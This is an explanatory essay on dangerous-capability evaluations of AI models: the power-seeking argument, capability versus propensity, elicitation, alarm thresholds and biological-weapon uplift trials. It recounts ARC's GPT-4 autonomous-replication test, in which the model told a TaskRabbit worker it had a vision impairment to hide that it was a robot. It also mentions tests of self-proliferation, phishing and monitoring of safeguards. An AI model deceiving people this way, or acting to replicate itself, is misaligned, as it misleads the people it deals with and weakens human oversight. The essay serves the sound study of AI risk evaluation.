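# Dangerous-capability evaluations and the attempt to turn speculative AI risk arguments into evidence

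## The charge of speculation and the proposal to test for danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to very large harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also run them, as do independent groups such as METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that published a predeployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

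Dangerous-capability evaluations took shape in 2023, partly in response to critics who said that researchers who feared an AI catastrophe were speculating. Those researchers had long arguments but few observations. Testing actual models was meant to produce results that both sides could inspect.

### Arguments from goals and incentives

Before 2023, arguments that AI posed a catastrophic risk were usually forecasts based on reasoning about goals and incentives. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in six premises. By 2070, the argument goes, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act. There will be strong incentives to build them. Systems with the aims their makers intended will be much harder to build than misaligned systems that still look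 attractive to deploy. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people, this will grow until humanity has lost all control, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough subjective probability, conditional on the ones before it, and arrived at about 5% for all six.

The step about seeking power relies on instrumental convergence, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. Some means, such as resources and continued operation, help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

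*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) found many cases in which a system followed the letter of its instructions but missed their purpose. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to circle and crash for points without ever finishing the race. But most clear examples came from toy settings, none had been catastrophic, and Hadshar knew of no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on the risk, and several said that such observations were only a small part of their reasons for concern. One said the best objection they had heard from outsiders was that anyone who accepted arguments of this sort "would also have to believe lots of other people saying crazy sounding things", and conceded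 that the outsiders had a point about the weakness of the evidence. Hadshar concluded that nobody could be very confident in either direction, and that this was itself a reason for serious concern.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the argument itself. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that many agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She argued that a person sent to fetch a coffee does not start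 by accumulating all the world's resources, and that expecting this of AI is "an assumption about the way intelligence works that isn't really correct".

More observations of almost any relevant kind would help answer the outsiders' complaint, but answering Thorstad's requires evidence specifically about what AI systems would pursue and how far they would go. The tests that emerged from 2023 mostly measured other things.

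### What a capability test measures

Evaluators distinguish a model's capability, what it is able to do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. For example, they can test capability by trying hard to get the model to write a working computer virus, and propensity by checking whether it would release one without being asked, given the chance.

Propensity is much harder to establish than capability. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and counts its sensible refusal in the models' favour. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had warned against relying on this kind of result. The paper noted that a model may say it does not object to being shut down, but that this is no evidence of how it would behave if it had a real opportunity to preserve itself.

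Interpreting a capability result requires a threat model, which is a stated path from the capability to the harm that specifies who acts, with what help and through which steps. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, from September 2023, gives a simple example. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today, and a future model might guide a would-be terrorist who lacks that expertise through the protocols in detail. This path doesn't require the model to have goals of its own, which is one reason tests for misuse can interest people who find the power-seeking argument far-fetched.

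If the terrorist could have found the same instructions with a search engine, the model has added little. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. OpenAI described an early, rough measurement of uplift in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Outside experts looked into questions about weapons with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 cut research time, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI added that, besides information, a weapon-maker needs materials and laboratory equipment that are often hard to get.

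An ordinary benchmark, such as a set of mathematics or coding problems with an answer key, ranks models by skill, and a reader can use the ranking without an account of how that skill could cause harm. A test for bias or toxicity measures harm in the output itself. For GPT-4, OpenAI prompted the model for hate speech and advice on self-harm, then used classifiers and human reviewers to estimate how often it produced them. A dangerous-capability test measures skill, as a benchmark does, but a high score is bad news, and the harm would occur several steps after the model produces its output.

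### The proposal of May 2023

Shevlane and colleagues wrote the fullest early statement of the idea. The 21 contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable models, and from the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes. They noted that developers already tested for bias, truthfulness and toxicity, and proposed adding tests for risks "extreme in scale". By this they meant damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. They did not cover harms caused by incompetent systems or wider social forces.

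Their list of dangerous capabilities, which they call non-exhaustive, has nine entries.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and evade detection once inside |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, keep track of what to withhold, pass as a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
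| Political strategy | Plan for political influence among many actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make and adapt plans with many dependent steps, including in unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and deployment apart, and know facts about itself |
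| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, buy computing power and run other AI systems |

Shevlane and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for getting from the list to a judgement of danger. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* that someone misuses it or that its aims are misaligned. The capability test thus supposes, for safety's sake, the premise that Thorstad attacks, that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, rather than testing it. A sceptic can therefore accept the test result without accepting the premise, and a high score is no evidence for the premise. Shevlane and colleagues propose to test propensity separately, with what they call alignment evaluations, which they expect to be the most challenging to build.

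Under the scheme Shevlane and colleagues propose, test results go into a risk assessment for the people who decide on training, deployment and security. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller models and tries to forecast the large model's capabilities. It repeats the tests at intervals during the run. If the results are worrying, it should delay or pause, study the cause, change the training method, or settle for a weaker model. Before release, a second assessment covers whether to deploy the model at all and with what guardrails. Testing continues after release because users find new applications and developers add new tools. Security also has to match the assessed risk, with precautions against outside hackers, disloyal staff and the model itself. Shevlane and colleagues want developers, external researchers and independent auditors all to supply test results. They leave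 open how binding the results should be, writing that the risk assessments "inform (or bind)" the important decisions.

The scheme was also meant to persuade. Shevlane and colleagues say that a good evaluation should be "legible", meaning that it presents a risk in a form that requires little technical understanding, because this helps to create common knowledge about the dangers of AI. They also recommend "educational demonstrations" for policymakers, the public and company leaders, in the form of videos or interactive demos, with the evaluation results as supplementary material to show scientific rigour. This is a reasonable way to inform busy people, but the demonstration that best holds a minister's attention may not be the strongest evidence. METR similarly hoped that responsible scaling policies, company rules that tie further development to test results, would appeal both to people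 who want a moratorium and to people who think it too early to worry.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it published a system card, a document on the model's risks, that described a test by ARC Evals. ARC Evals was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and later became METR. Its test of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude is the oldest entry in the list of assessments that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

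In the system card, OpenAI justified the test with the old argument that the best plans for most possible objectives involve seeking power, because power is useful for almost anything. ARC, however, tested whether GPT-4 was able to replicate itself and gather resources without help. The team later described this ability more fully in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), calling it "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, turn money into computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there.

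ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, a risk that OpenAI itself called "speculative". ARC wrapped the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The team then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more and set up further copies. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication. OpenAI cautioned that ARC had tested earlier versions of the model and had not been able to fine-tune them for the tasks, and that a reliable judgement would require fine-tuning and testing the final version.

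People retold an example that took up a few lines of the system card, and hardly anyone mentioned the finding itself. In the example, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, laughing, if he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

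The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* gives a fuller record. ARC's prompt told the model to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and supplied a TaskRabbit login, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with 250 dollars on it. The model had no working web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what the screen showed. The worker opened the account. When the model then met a CAPTCHA at the login page, it proposed to hand the puzzle to another copy of itself, and the researcher replaced this with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. After the worker's question, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, which nobody had suggested. By the time it had given the worker five stars and a 10% tip, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher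 ended the test. ARC explained that it had allowed small interventions to explore abilities just out of reach of current models. Its later method dropped that kind of help.

The episode is some evidence of capability, since the model produced a plausible lie at the right moment and a real person went on helping. Quanta Magazine objects that chatbots exist to produce plausible text and that poor eyesight is a statistically likely excuse. That may well be true, but explaining the ability doesn't show that the model lacks it. The episode is weak evidence of propensity because it is a single case and the researchers had already given the model a false identity to work under.

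Later accounts dropped these distinctions. The Washington Times (2023) reported the story within a day, and Vice based its article on OpenAI's summary. The headline of The Independent's *‘No, I’m not a robot’* said that the model "tricks worker into thinking it is human". In the autumn of 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that GPT-4 had come up with TaskRabbit itself as a way round the puzzle, and concluded that it could manipulate people. Scholars repeated the story too. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) treats the run as a demonstration of general intelligence and agency "without explicit instruction", although the prompt instructed the model to hire a human and the test as a whole ended in failure. The misreading bears on the paper's subject, which is human responsibility for AI.

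Quanta Magazine called Harari's version "wildly misleading" and suspected that OpenAI had left out the human help because a frightening product is good advertising. OpenAI did leave it out, but the same few pages of the system card also report that GPT-4 failed, which makes the advertising motive seem less likely. Quanta had to correct its own account of how people had guided the model, and the corrected text still credits OpenAI's researchers with what ARC's researchers did.

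### Three questions

The view that tests like this one turned a speculative argument into evidence combines several claims, and some of them could be true without the others.

It is unclear how well the tests measure the risk. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could survive and spread on its own, but it tested unfinished versions of the model, without fine-tuning, on a handful of tasks, and a researcher sometimes helped. Such help makes a model look more capable, while the lack of fine-tuning may have made it look less capable, and the result doesn't show which effect was larger.

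When OpenAI released the model, it also stated that judging it reliably would require more experiments. ARC's finding was reassuring, so the case does not show whether an alarming one would have changed the company's decision.

The GPT-4 test reached a far larger audience than Carlsmith's six premises probably ever will, but that audience heard mostly about the model's lie. The story frightened people without teaching them much about whether the model could replicate, and those who later read the transcript had a new reason to distrust similar stories.

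## How a feared harm is turned into a test and what a score can show

The GPT-4 test did not settle how to turn a worry about AI into a task that a model can pass or fail, or how to judge danger from the result. Evaluators have since worked out these steps in more detail, often using the example of a novice who wants to make a biological weapon and asks a model for help. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through this example at length. Holden Karnofsky has a stake in the method, since he worked with METR on responsible scaling policies and is married to the president of Anthropic, but he is open about how far the tests of 2024 fell short of the danger they were meant to track.

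### Who needs help, and with what

An evaluator starts by choosing a threat model. Karnofsky's is much like METR's example of an AI model that guides a would-be terrorist. He thinks someone with the right training could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to get, and might be able to coach a beginner remotely through messages, photographs and video. In his view, the risk has stayed low because few people have the expertise and very few of them want to use it this way. He cites testimony to the US Congress that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public, and adds that others might put the number lower.

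Experts disagree about how easy biological weapons are to make, and Karnofsky accepts that strict controls on precursor materials and on DNA synthesis, the production of genetic material to order, might stop even a well-advised beginner. The danger therefore depends partly on facts that no test of a model can measure. Shevlane and colleagues add that evaluators cannot foresee every path to extreme harm. For example, a test built around novices would probably miss a model that was useless to beginners but could help a government laboratory design a new weapon.

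The evaluator then has to specify who the novice is and how much help counts as dangerous. Karnofsky's novice has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. A model has the dangerous capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, "for instance, greater than 10 percent", of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Companies' definitions were vaguer at the time. Google DeepMind wrote of "significantly enabling a non-expert" and OpenAI of "meaningfully improved assistance". Two teams could interpret either phrase differently and build tests of very different difficulty.

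It also matters which part of the work a novice can't do alone. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a blog post written in August 2024, identifies laboratory practice as the scarce expertise. Biologists work from protocols, or step-by-step plans, and have to adapt each one to their own laboratory, as a cook adjusts a meringue recipe to a different oven. They also have manual skills that take months to learn. Someone who has never used a pipette may measure tiny volumes wrongly or contaminate a sample, and may not know what to ask an adviser when the work goes wrong.

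One reader of the post, who had learned to pipette in high school, called this "a very thin line of defense" and argued that many people with some laboratory experience could teach a layperson the basics. This is a fair objection to any trial that uses only complete beginners. Even if they all fail at the bench, that is weak evidence of how a group with one former laboratory assistant would do.

### Four kinds of test

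The most direct test would be the ideal experiment that Karnofsky describes. Determined and reasonably talented people without expertise get time, money, basic equipment and the AI model, and try to produce and release a biological weapon. A control group gets the same resources, but with search engines and textbooks instead of the model. The evaluator counts the successes in each group. If both groups did well, biological weapons would be alarmingly easy to make, but the model would have made little difference and restricting it would not help much. Nobody can run this experiment, because a successful participant would have released a weapon.

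A laboratory trial can keep the participants, bench work and control group but use a harmless stand-in, a pathogen that cannot spread among humans but is about as difficult to handle as a dangerous one. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* outlines an ambitious version in which each participant gets 50,000 dollars, three months and a secure laboratory equipped like one in a garage. Participants have to find and adapt a protocol, buy the equipment and learn the techniques, and anyone who makes the virus wins a large prize. In a loose precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear bomb without access to classified information.

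A trial that uses a safe proxy task in place of making a weapon cannot directly check whether the two are equally hard. To keep the study affordable, organisers may also shorten the work or test only its hardest parts, but a person who can do each part under supervision might still fail to put them together in secret. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a partial remedy. Researchers would describe many tasks along common dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and check whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on other safe tasks at a set degree of similarity. Their example of a strong enough prediction is an R² above 0.25 on new data, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance. That is a low bar for a decision about weapons, and applying the result to the dangerous task would still be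 an extrapolation.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to compare people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They measure uplift as a ratio, U = H<sub>AI</sub> / H, where H<sub>AI</sub> is how well people do with the model and H is how well they do with ordinary tools. If 5% of participants succeeded without the model and 15% with it, U would be 3. If only people with the model succeeded, U would be infinite, which they treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. A small trial can easily trigger this flag by chance. With 20 people in each group, one success with the model and none without it would be enough.

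Small trials can also make a model look safer than it is. Researchers often report "no significant difference" between two groups, which may only mean that they had too few participants to detect one. Missing a danger is worse here than raising a false alarm, so Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. When a trial finds nothing, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of that size. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold increase in the success rate, although a government might well worry about a model that tripled it.

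Karnofsky next suggests replacing the AI model with a human expert who plays the part of a future model. One group of participants can message the expert and the other cannot. The result is not evidence about any existing AI system, but it helps to identify the scarce expertise, because the organisers can see where participants get stuck and when advice helps them continue. The study also checks the threat model. If beginners failed even when they could message a virologist, a model that merely equalled the virologist would presumably not be enough either.

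Evaluators can then use the messages to build shorter tests. They might show a model a participant's photograph of a project that has gone wrong and compare the model's diagnosis with the expert's. Such a test gives the model a good question at the right moment, but a novice working alone might never have thought to ask it.

Question sets are the easiest tests to run, and Karnofsky reports that relatively simple tests of this sort were the most common in 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Early insights from developing question-answer evaluations for frontier AI* describes how evaluators prompt a model with hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, while open-ended ones give a fuller picture but are harder to write and grade. Question sets require no laboratory and no months of waiting, but they also involve no novices, so a high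 score shows that the model has the knowledge without showing whether a beginner could use it.

Benchmarks and human trials could in principle be combined. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest running human trials on some models and fitting a regression that predicts uplift from scores on public benchmarks. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift within days and run another trial only as a spot check or when the estimate crossed a preset level. The method needs benchmarks on which models' scores still differ, so it would lose its value as scores approached the maximum.

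### Getting the model's best performance

A model may score badly because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had been in use for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when they had it reason step by step. Elicitation means trying to find such overlooked abilities in time, through better prompts, extra tools or further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the aim as testing models at the upper limit of what they can do.

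METR (2024) measured how much a model's score depends on later training and on the tools and prompts it is given. It gave versions of GPT-4 a set of 195 fairly easy tasks in coding, computer administration and research, none chosen for being dangerous. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on about 5%. The June 2023 version, running in the same simple program, succeeded on about 30%. METR then added tools, improved the prompts and had a second model pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the figure to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

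METR took the result as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily make a well-trained model much more capable. But its researchers could only fine-tune the model through OpenAI's public service, and full access might have produced larger gains. They also found that two popular open-source programs for running such models did noticeably worse than their own simplest one. A careless tester could therefore lower a model's score without realising it and underestimate what the model can do.

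Refusals can also hide a dangerous capability from a test. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about weapons, a test of the released version might measure only the refusals. But users have found ways around such training, and someone who stole the model could remove it. OpenAI therefore promised in its 2023 policy to test versions without safeguards, fine-tuned for the misuse being tested. According to *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, no other company had made this commitment, and there was limited evidence that OpenAI had kept it.

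Evaluators can always try another way to raise a model's score, so they need a rule for when to stop. Under METR's (2024) example protocol for testing whether models could do harm autonomously, elicitation is adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Somebody should also read the records of failed attempts to check that the model failed because of the task and not a software fault. Whether another team could do better is still a matter of judgement, but an outside reviewer can at least try to improve the score.

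Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. If the test questions are on the public web, the model may have memorised the answers during training, so test designers try to keep the questions private. An inflated score causes a false alarm, whereas poor elicitation can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

### Where to draw the line

Because a model can improve between tests, developers try to set the alarm threshold below the level of capability that worries them. In its first responsible scaling policy, which Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic committed to testing again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the computing power used for training adjusted for better methods. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin. If a model fell just below the threshold at one test, a fourfold increase in effective compute before the next should still leave it short of the dangerous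 level.

A safety margin measured in computing power works only if ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power. Shevlane and colleagues warn that some abilities appear only at larger scale. If so, even a margin that looks comfortable may not keep a model below a dangerous level of skill.

METR's protocol treats uncertainty about a model's capabilities as a reason against release. The developer runs the tasks, combines the results into one score, adds an allowance for what the model might gain from further training or better elicitation, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. If the developer needs to be 95% confident that the model is below the threshold and the data do not support this, it must either treat the model as above the threshold or repeat the runs until the data do support it, correcting for having checked the results more than once.

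The protocol is much less specific about where to set the threshold. METR wrote that it did not yet have a general mapping from scores to precautions that it felt it could defend. Others had the same difficulty setting a threshold for the novice. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024, it found strict pass and fail criteria hard to define with confidence. It set a low bar. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would consult experts and read the transcripts closely to establish whether the danger was real or the bar was too cautious. OpenAI treated a score of at least 8 out of 10 on written tasks as a sign of increased concern, but conceded that the number was fairly arbitrary.

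Like Anthropic, METR recommended that a developer whose model crossed a cautious threshold should often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards, because early tests were crude and a delay to gather more information was feasible. METR also recognized that a company under commercial pressure would be writing the new test just after failing the old one, and could easily design it to produce the result it wanted.

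### What a fail and a pass are worth

Advising a novice through months of laboratory work is much harder than answering questions about virology, so a model that can't answer the questions almost certainly can't give the advice. Most early tests relied on this inference. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, said that the goal under responsible scaling policies was to argue that a model would not be dangerous, and called this "a really hard claim to support". The easiest way to support it is to show that the model fails an inexpensive test, and this was often enough while models were weak.

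Failing such a test can be stronger evidence than passing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10% of models at some stage of development could guide a novice to a weapon, and that 95% of these capable models pass the question set. Suppose that 60% of the incapable models also pass, because they know plenty of biology but couldn't guide anybody through the work. Out of 1,000 models, 95 capable and 540 incapable ones would pass, while 5 capable and 360 incapable ones would fail. About 15% of the models that passed would therefore be capable, compared with about 1.4% of those that failed.

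| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable of guiding the novice | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not capable | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| All models | 635 | 365 | 1,000 |

A developer learns a lot from a fail here, but rather little from a pass. Of the 365 models that fail, 5 are dangerous, so a fail lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.4%. Of the 635 that pass, 95 are dangerous, so a pass raises the probability only to about 15%.

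How much a failed test reveals depends on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are capable, and that poor prompting lets them pass only 60% of the time, the same rate as the incapable ones. Then 40 capable and 360 incapable models fail, so the probability that a failing model is dangerous is 40 in 400, which is the 10% the developer started with. The developer has learned nothing, but its report of a failed test would look the same as if the prompting had been good. Running five question sets does not solve this if the same poor prompting holds the model back in all of them.

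*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that safety arguments often rest on the premise that a model which doesn't show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. By itself, a test result sets only a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. Anthropic acknowledged in its own policy that nobody could yet truly put an upper bound on what such models can do. A failed test is evidence of an upper bound only if we also accept that the testers tried hard enough to elicit the capability.

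A harder test would reverse the pattern. In another invented example, a capable model passes a realistic laboratory trial 80% of the time and an incapable one only 2% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that the model is capable from 10% to about 82%. An evaluator who wants strong evidence of danger therefore needs a task that harmless models hardly ever pass, and such tasks are slow and expensive to build.

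### When models pass the easy tests

Models soon began to do well on the question sets. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored about 79%. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies had implicitly relied on low scores to justify their releases. They could no longer do this, but a high score on LAB-Bench did not show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

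In the illustrative case, the developer now faces a 15% probability that its model is dangerous. Someone who worries most about the possible deaths may think this is reason enough to delay a release, while someone who worries about the lost benefits, or doubts the initial 10%, may want much better evidence before delaying it. Both can accept the score, so the test cannot settle their disagreement. Karnofsky later used the term "grey zone" for the position of a developer that can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, and this became a serious problem for the companies' commitments.

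When a model passed a test, the usual response was to write a somewhat harder one. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that this only postpones the problem. If the model passes the new test too, a critic can still point to something the test left out, and if the model is dangerous, the developer may have no test ready that would convince anyone. The post proposes working backwards from a trial so realistic that experts would accept a pass as grounds for very costly measures. The experts would still have to agree on how many participants must succeed, and the post asks whether 5% would be enough or whether it would take 50%.

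*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls a similar idea "limit evals". These are the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could in principle build and run within about a year. The limit eval here would test whether the model can guide a novice all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Evaluators could then design cheaper tests of skills that this task requires, so that failing one would be evidence that the model would fail the limit eval.

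A model that passed the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, since the real world differs from a controlled trial. But there would be no practical way left to find out, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly. That recommendation is a rule about the burden of proof, so a sceptic can reject it without disputing any measurement, although that is harder after agreeing to the trial in advance.

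Developers can also concede that the model might be able to help the novice but argue that their safeguards would block that help. Evaluators then test whether the model reliably refuses, or whether a monitoring system catches the attempt. Chan told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready to depend on such tests, which were still rudimentary and had no common standard. A developer that takes this route adds safeguards without learning whether the novice could have succeeded with the model's help.

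## What tests of help with biological weapons have found

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon. They began with planning exercises on paper, then used sets of questions, and in the summer of 2025 had novices do laboratory work. Models beat most specialists on questions about practical virology, but in the largest public laboratory trial, novices with models completed the work about as rarely as novices without them.

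### Planning on paper

In the first exercise, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training asked several chatbots to help them plan a biological attack. The organisers concluded that such models would put pandemic agents within reach of people with little or no laboratory training. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the exercise lacked a critical baseline, since nobody checked what the students could have found on the internet.

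RAND, an American research organisation, added that comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Forty-five people with varying knowledge of biology and language models worked in small teams, playing the part of attackers. Each team was randomly assigned either the internet alone or the internet and a model. Judges scored the teams' plans, and those written with a model did not score significantly higher. Mouton and colleagues presented this result as exploratory and did not rule out that later models would help more. With so few teams, one unusually able member could also have shifted the average score of either group of teams.

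In the same month, January 2024, OpenAI published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of a weapon, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model marked the answers out of 10.

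GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and by 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so both could plausibly be due to chance. Participants with the model were no faster, unlike the experts who had tried GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" but acknowledged that a trial with 100 people could detect only very large effects. Only the biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so refusals may partly explain the smaller gain among the students, who are closer to the novice in the threat model.

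Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant without a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance, so the standard practice is to require stronger evidence for each one. This reduces false positives but also means that some real effects are missed. Walsh asked whether statistical significance was the right test. OpenAI had similar doubts and called for research into how large an increase would matter.

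Peppin and colleagues used these studies to argue that the evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. They also cited Anthropic's test of Claude 3, for which the company reported "minor uplift" but gave few details. The three studies that compared a model with the internet are less independent than they look, because one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all of them.

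Peppin and colleagues also objected that the threat model covers only an early stage of an attack. They knew of no empirical study of how better information changes the chance of success at later stages. They recommended studying every stage and paying more attention to AI models built specifically for biology.

This is a good case that the danger was unproven in 2024. But Peppin and colleagues go further, saying that access to information through the models of the time "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack compared with the internet. Studies that could detect only very large effects cannot support that claim. Some of the contributors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which would pay part of the cost of mandatory testing, though most were at universities and research institutes.

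### Virologists and models answer the same questions

In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, released the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions describe laboratory work that has gone wrong and ask what to do about it, often with a photograph. The test is meant to measure practical know-how that textbooks leave out, using questions whose answers nobody could look up.

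SecureBio gave three dozen leading virologists the parts of a test that matched their specialities and let them use the internet. Their average score was 22.1%, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model of the time outperformed 94% of them, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

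The question format makes everyone's score look low, so the virologists' 22% average does not mean they knew little about their field. Each question lists several statements, and the person answering has to identify all the correct ones. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only about 24% of the time (0.75<sup>5</sup>). The models faced the same format, so it does not explain why they did better.

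Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that by May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. But scores from different developers are hard to compare. Hindustan Times says the test has 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of tests on its own model, counts 279. The developer used only the 107 questions that need no image. The report notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and it treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

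Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative than the other question sets that companies commonly used. The error-correction part of LAB-Bench, for example, uses published protocols with errors added, so an attacker could look up the correct version. Another question set resembles a science quiz. Ho and Berg are still wary of inferring from any set of questions that a model would help an amateur.

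### Acting without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The level was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

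Anthropic did not claim that Claude Opus 4 had this ability. It called the decision precautionary and provisional, and said the model's knowledge had improved so much that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic had run ten biology evaluations on the model, including a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without its help. Zhang and colleagues write that this trial showed notable uplift and contributed to the decision, but they also describe earlier uplift studies, including Anthropic's, as extremely small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants.

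Outsiders could not check much of this. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic had not published the scoring guide for the planning trial or the range of possible scores. The company gave the internet-only group's performance as 25% and set one of its danger thresholds at a fivefold gain, which would be 125%. If the highest possible score was 100%, nobody could have reached that threshold. Ho and Berg doubt that security concerns explain omissions such as the range of a score, though companies do have a reason to withhold details that might help an attacker. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how gains on such a test translated into real-world gains.

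Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Futurism quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying he was more worried about amateurs copying weapons that experts already understood than about entirely new ones. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI argued that it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

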